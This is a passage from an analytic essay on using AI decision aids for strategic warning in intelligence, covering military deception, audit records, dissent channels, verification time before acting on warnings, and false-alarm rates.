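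A larger deception preceded Ukraine's attack on the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024. Ukraine could not hide the troops it massed in neighbouring Sumy, so it presented them as a defence against a Russian incursion. It also encouraged both Russia and its own allies to believe that it could no longer attack on a large scale. Ryan and Singer compare this with Egypt's exercises in 1973. They think talk of a "transparent" battlefield is overstated, because a truly transparent battlefield would make surprise impossible.

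Deceivers plan for better sensors, so improving sensors does not automatically solve the problem. Under NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, planners should make a deception verifiable by the enemy's own collectors and present it through several channels. An aid that reports high confidence as soon as three sensors agree is therefore responding as a deception planner would want.

Open sources have the same weakness. Analysts of the war use NASA's public map of fires to estimate how much artillery each side is firing, but the satellites detect heat regardless of who lit the fire. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that data from dating apps could help map troop movements. Both armies already run fake profiles on these apps to trick soldiers into revealing information, so an analyst who counted profiles near a base could be including fake ones created by the enemy.

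These cases show that trained observers with many sensors can still be fooled, but not how often. The selection may be biased, because successful deceptions make better stories than failed ones and Ukraine's armed forces supported the research visits. Most of the examples concern battles in a war that everyone knew was under way.

### What officials told interviewers

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British leaders, and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study of how analysts should present findings that come partly from AI. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and officials and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials reacted to the output of an imaginary AI system during a threat to an election.

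Officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. This is sensible, but it leaves people to do the explaining, which is the harder part of warning. They also trusted an AI finding more when intelligence from other, more easily understood sources supported it. This protects against a faulty program, but not against an adversary who has deceived the other sources too.

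Hughes and colleagues warn that an AI tool can search "the same haystack repeatedly". Its early results influence what an agency collects next, so the new data resemble the old and the tool's confidence rises. They also see a risk in avoiding AI, because analysts who cannot read all the available material may miss something important. Their study did not cover attacks on the AI systems themselves. Officials who knew researchers were watching may also have been more careful than they would be in a real crisis.

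Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed officials, academics and people in industry. Some doubted that AI would ever predict wars years ahead or identify the moment one would start. The researchers saw the most promise in tracking signs of rising risk and working out what might follow a shock that has just happened.

Some interviewees suggested testing whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the attacks of September 2001 from the information available beforehand. This is a poor test for a language model because its training data includes the outcomes of those events. Crises that occurred after the model was trained, including ones that ended peacefully, would make a better test.

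### A display for evidence that does not decide the question

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that displays arguments as parts an analyst can move, question or remove. A language model extracts claims and evidence from documents and links each item to its source passage. The model can propose changes to the analyst's argument, but none takes effect until a person accepts it.

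In one demonstration, the analyst uses five public assessments of the supply chain to ask whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters two opposing judgements, "can" and "cannot", and the model marks whether each item of evidence supports or opposes each judgement. The results appear in an ACH table, with the items that best distinguish between the judgements at the top.

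Most of the evidence was consistent with both judgements. Reliance on China and limited American production do not show how fast new factories could open. The analyst recorded that the question was open and listed the milestones in processing and manufacturing that would help settle it. A summary that only listed the facts could have left readers to take them as proof that the shortage would last. In a warning aid, the same kind of table could prompt a search for evidence that fits an attack but not an exercise.

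GroundWork can also show how much a conclusion depends on one kind of source. In a medical example, 16 items supported the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helped patients and 4 opposed it. But 12 of the 16 came from four studies in mice, and the main trial in patients had failed. In a legal example, setting aside one official report removed half the supporting evidence.

The design is vulnerable to deception. Its comparison view omits items the model rates as neutral, so a mistaken rating could hide a true warning. An adversary also has the most reason to fake the items at the top, so a version for strategic warning would need to show, beside each item, who could have planted it and what they would have had to give up to do it.

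Nobody has yet shown that GroundWork improves judgements. Vink and colleagues demonstrated it to four professionals, none of them from intelligence, and did not compare it with other tools. They built it for a fixed set of documents, while a warning analyst receives new reports every day.

### Records that travel with a claim

British standards for intelligence analysis grew out of the failure over Iraq's weapons. Hughes and colleagues trace them to two inquiries, the Butler Review of 2004 and the Chilcot report of 2016, which called for clarity about how reliable sources are and for a culture that welcomes challenge. One of the standards' requirements is that analysis be auditable, which a decision aid could meet by keeping several kinds of record.

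Each claim would carry a link to the original report, along with the report's date and a list of everyone who handled or summarised it. Every later summary has to keep this information, because a program that reads another program's output may otherwise treat a rumour as a finding. If an informant turns out to have lied, the aid can then find and recalculate every conclusion that relied on them. GroundWork does part of this by marking a stored summary as out of date when the argument it is based on changes.

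Probasco and colleagues advise saying that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of the cases where the same indicators appeared, rather than just that an uprising is 90% likely. Readers can then see what the number means and ask whether today's case is similar. The statement should also give the number of cases, since 9 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

The leading explanation would appear alongside its most serious rivals. Each would come with its probability, the evidence that separates it from the others, and the harm of wrongly rejecting it, as in the two-weight scheme proposed after the Soviet war scare.

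When analysts dismiss a report, the aid would record who dismissed it, when, and what innocent explanation they gave. Every month it would assess the dismissed reports together. Suppose analysts have dismissed six reports, each twice as likely before an attack as in peacetime. If the six are independent, they are together 64 times as likely before an attack, which would raise a 0.5% chance of attack to 24%.

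The reasons in the log matter as much as the total. If one exercise explains all six reports, the reports are not independent, and analysts should focus on whether the exercise is genuine. If each report has a separate, unrelated explanation, as Aman's did in 1973, analysts should ask how likely it is that all six explanations are true.

**Expiry dates.** Hughes and colleagues call for regular checks of AI systems and cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models became less accurate over time. Assumptions about an adversary also go out of date. An aid could give each assumption an expiry date and show the estimate without any that nobody had renewed. With six-month expiry dates, Aman would have had to ask in the spring of 1973 what new evidence showed that Egypt was still waiting for bombers, a condition Sadat had abandoned the previous October.

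Renewing an assumption can become a formality. Days before the 2023 attack, Israel's red teams re-examined the belief that Hamas was deterred and largely agreed with it. Analysts who want to renew an assumption should therefore have to name a recent observation that would probably have looked different if the assumption were false.

### Dissent that reaches the top

In 1973 and 2023, junior officers wrote correct warnings that their superiors rejected or failed to pass on. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 handbook, published in response to the Chilcot report, permits all staff to challenge decisions and explains how to do so reasonably. But permission is not enough if the person being challenged controls the only route to more senior staff. An aid could attach a one-page dissent to the estimate, let superiors reply to the dissent but not remove it, and record whether the decision-maker had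 opened it.

Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a US research programme to build tools that assess the evidence and reasoning in analysts' reports. Such a tool could help a junior analyst turn a suspicion into an argument that a minister can follow. But it could not have made V's superiors take her seriously, because her argument was already clear.

### Time to verify before acting

People can act on a warning before anyone knows what it means. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, proposes four questions to ask before responding to an AI warning. The table applies them to four possible responses.

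| Response | Visible to the adversary? | Reversible? | Creates a commitment? | Narrows later options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order more satellite images | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
| Recall key staff from leave | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Move troops to the border | Yes | Slowly | Partly | Partly |
| Promise publicly to defend an ally | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Leaders could authorise the first two in advance, so that they begin as soon as the aid raises an alarm. The last two should normally wait until people have checked the alarm against sources the aid did not use. A frightened adversary may mistake troops at the border for preparations to attack, and its reaction would then seem to confirm the original warning.

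RSIS accepts that delay can be dangerous. The time available for checking a warning is the expected notice minus the time the response takes. If an attack seems three days away and calling up reserves takes two, leaders have one day to check, and they should decide at the start what they will do if they still have no answer when it ends. In October 1973, Israel's final warning came too late to check, so Israel could have gained time only by acting on earlier, weaker signs.

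### Would all this overload leaders?

Leaders have little time, and an aid that gives them more alternatives, dissents and alarms could make their decisions slower or worse. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. An adversary could deliberately cause the same delay by triggering many small alarms, much as Russia's decoy drones strain Ukraine's air defences. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that leaders who receive a warning early may decide it can wait.

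False alarms multiply quickly when an aid watches many indicators. Suppose it watches 20 independent indicators and each gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100. At least one false alarm will occur on 18% of days, or about 66 days a year. If the aid alerts leaders only when three or more indicators go off on the same day, false alerts fall to about one every three years. The real rate would be higher, because an ordinary exercise sets off several indicators together. An adversary who knew the rule could try to trigger only two at a time, so analysts should still see the single alarms and add them up over weeks.

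Most of the practices above produce records for analysts, which leaders need to read only when a decision depends on them. Hughes and colleagues recommend layering information this way, with a plain summary on top, technical detail on request, and a short optional briefing before important decisions that rely on AI. But an inconvenient possibility can end up in the lower layers, as the possibility of genuine Soviet fear did in the American estimate of May 1984. The top layer should therefore include any alternative that would change what leaders do if they accepted it, even if analysts think it unlikely.
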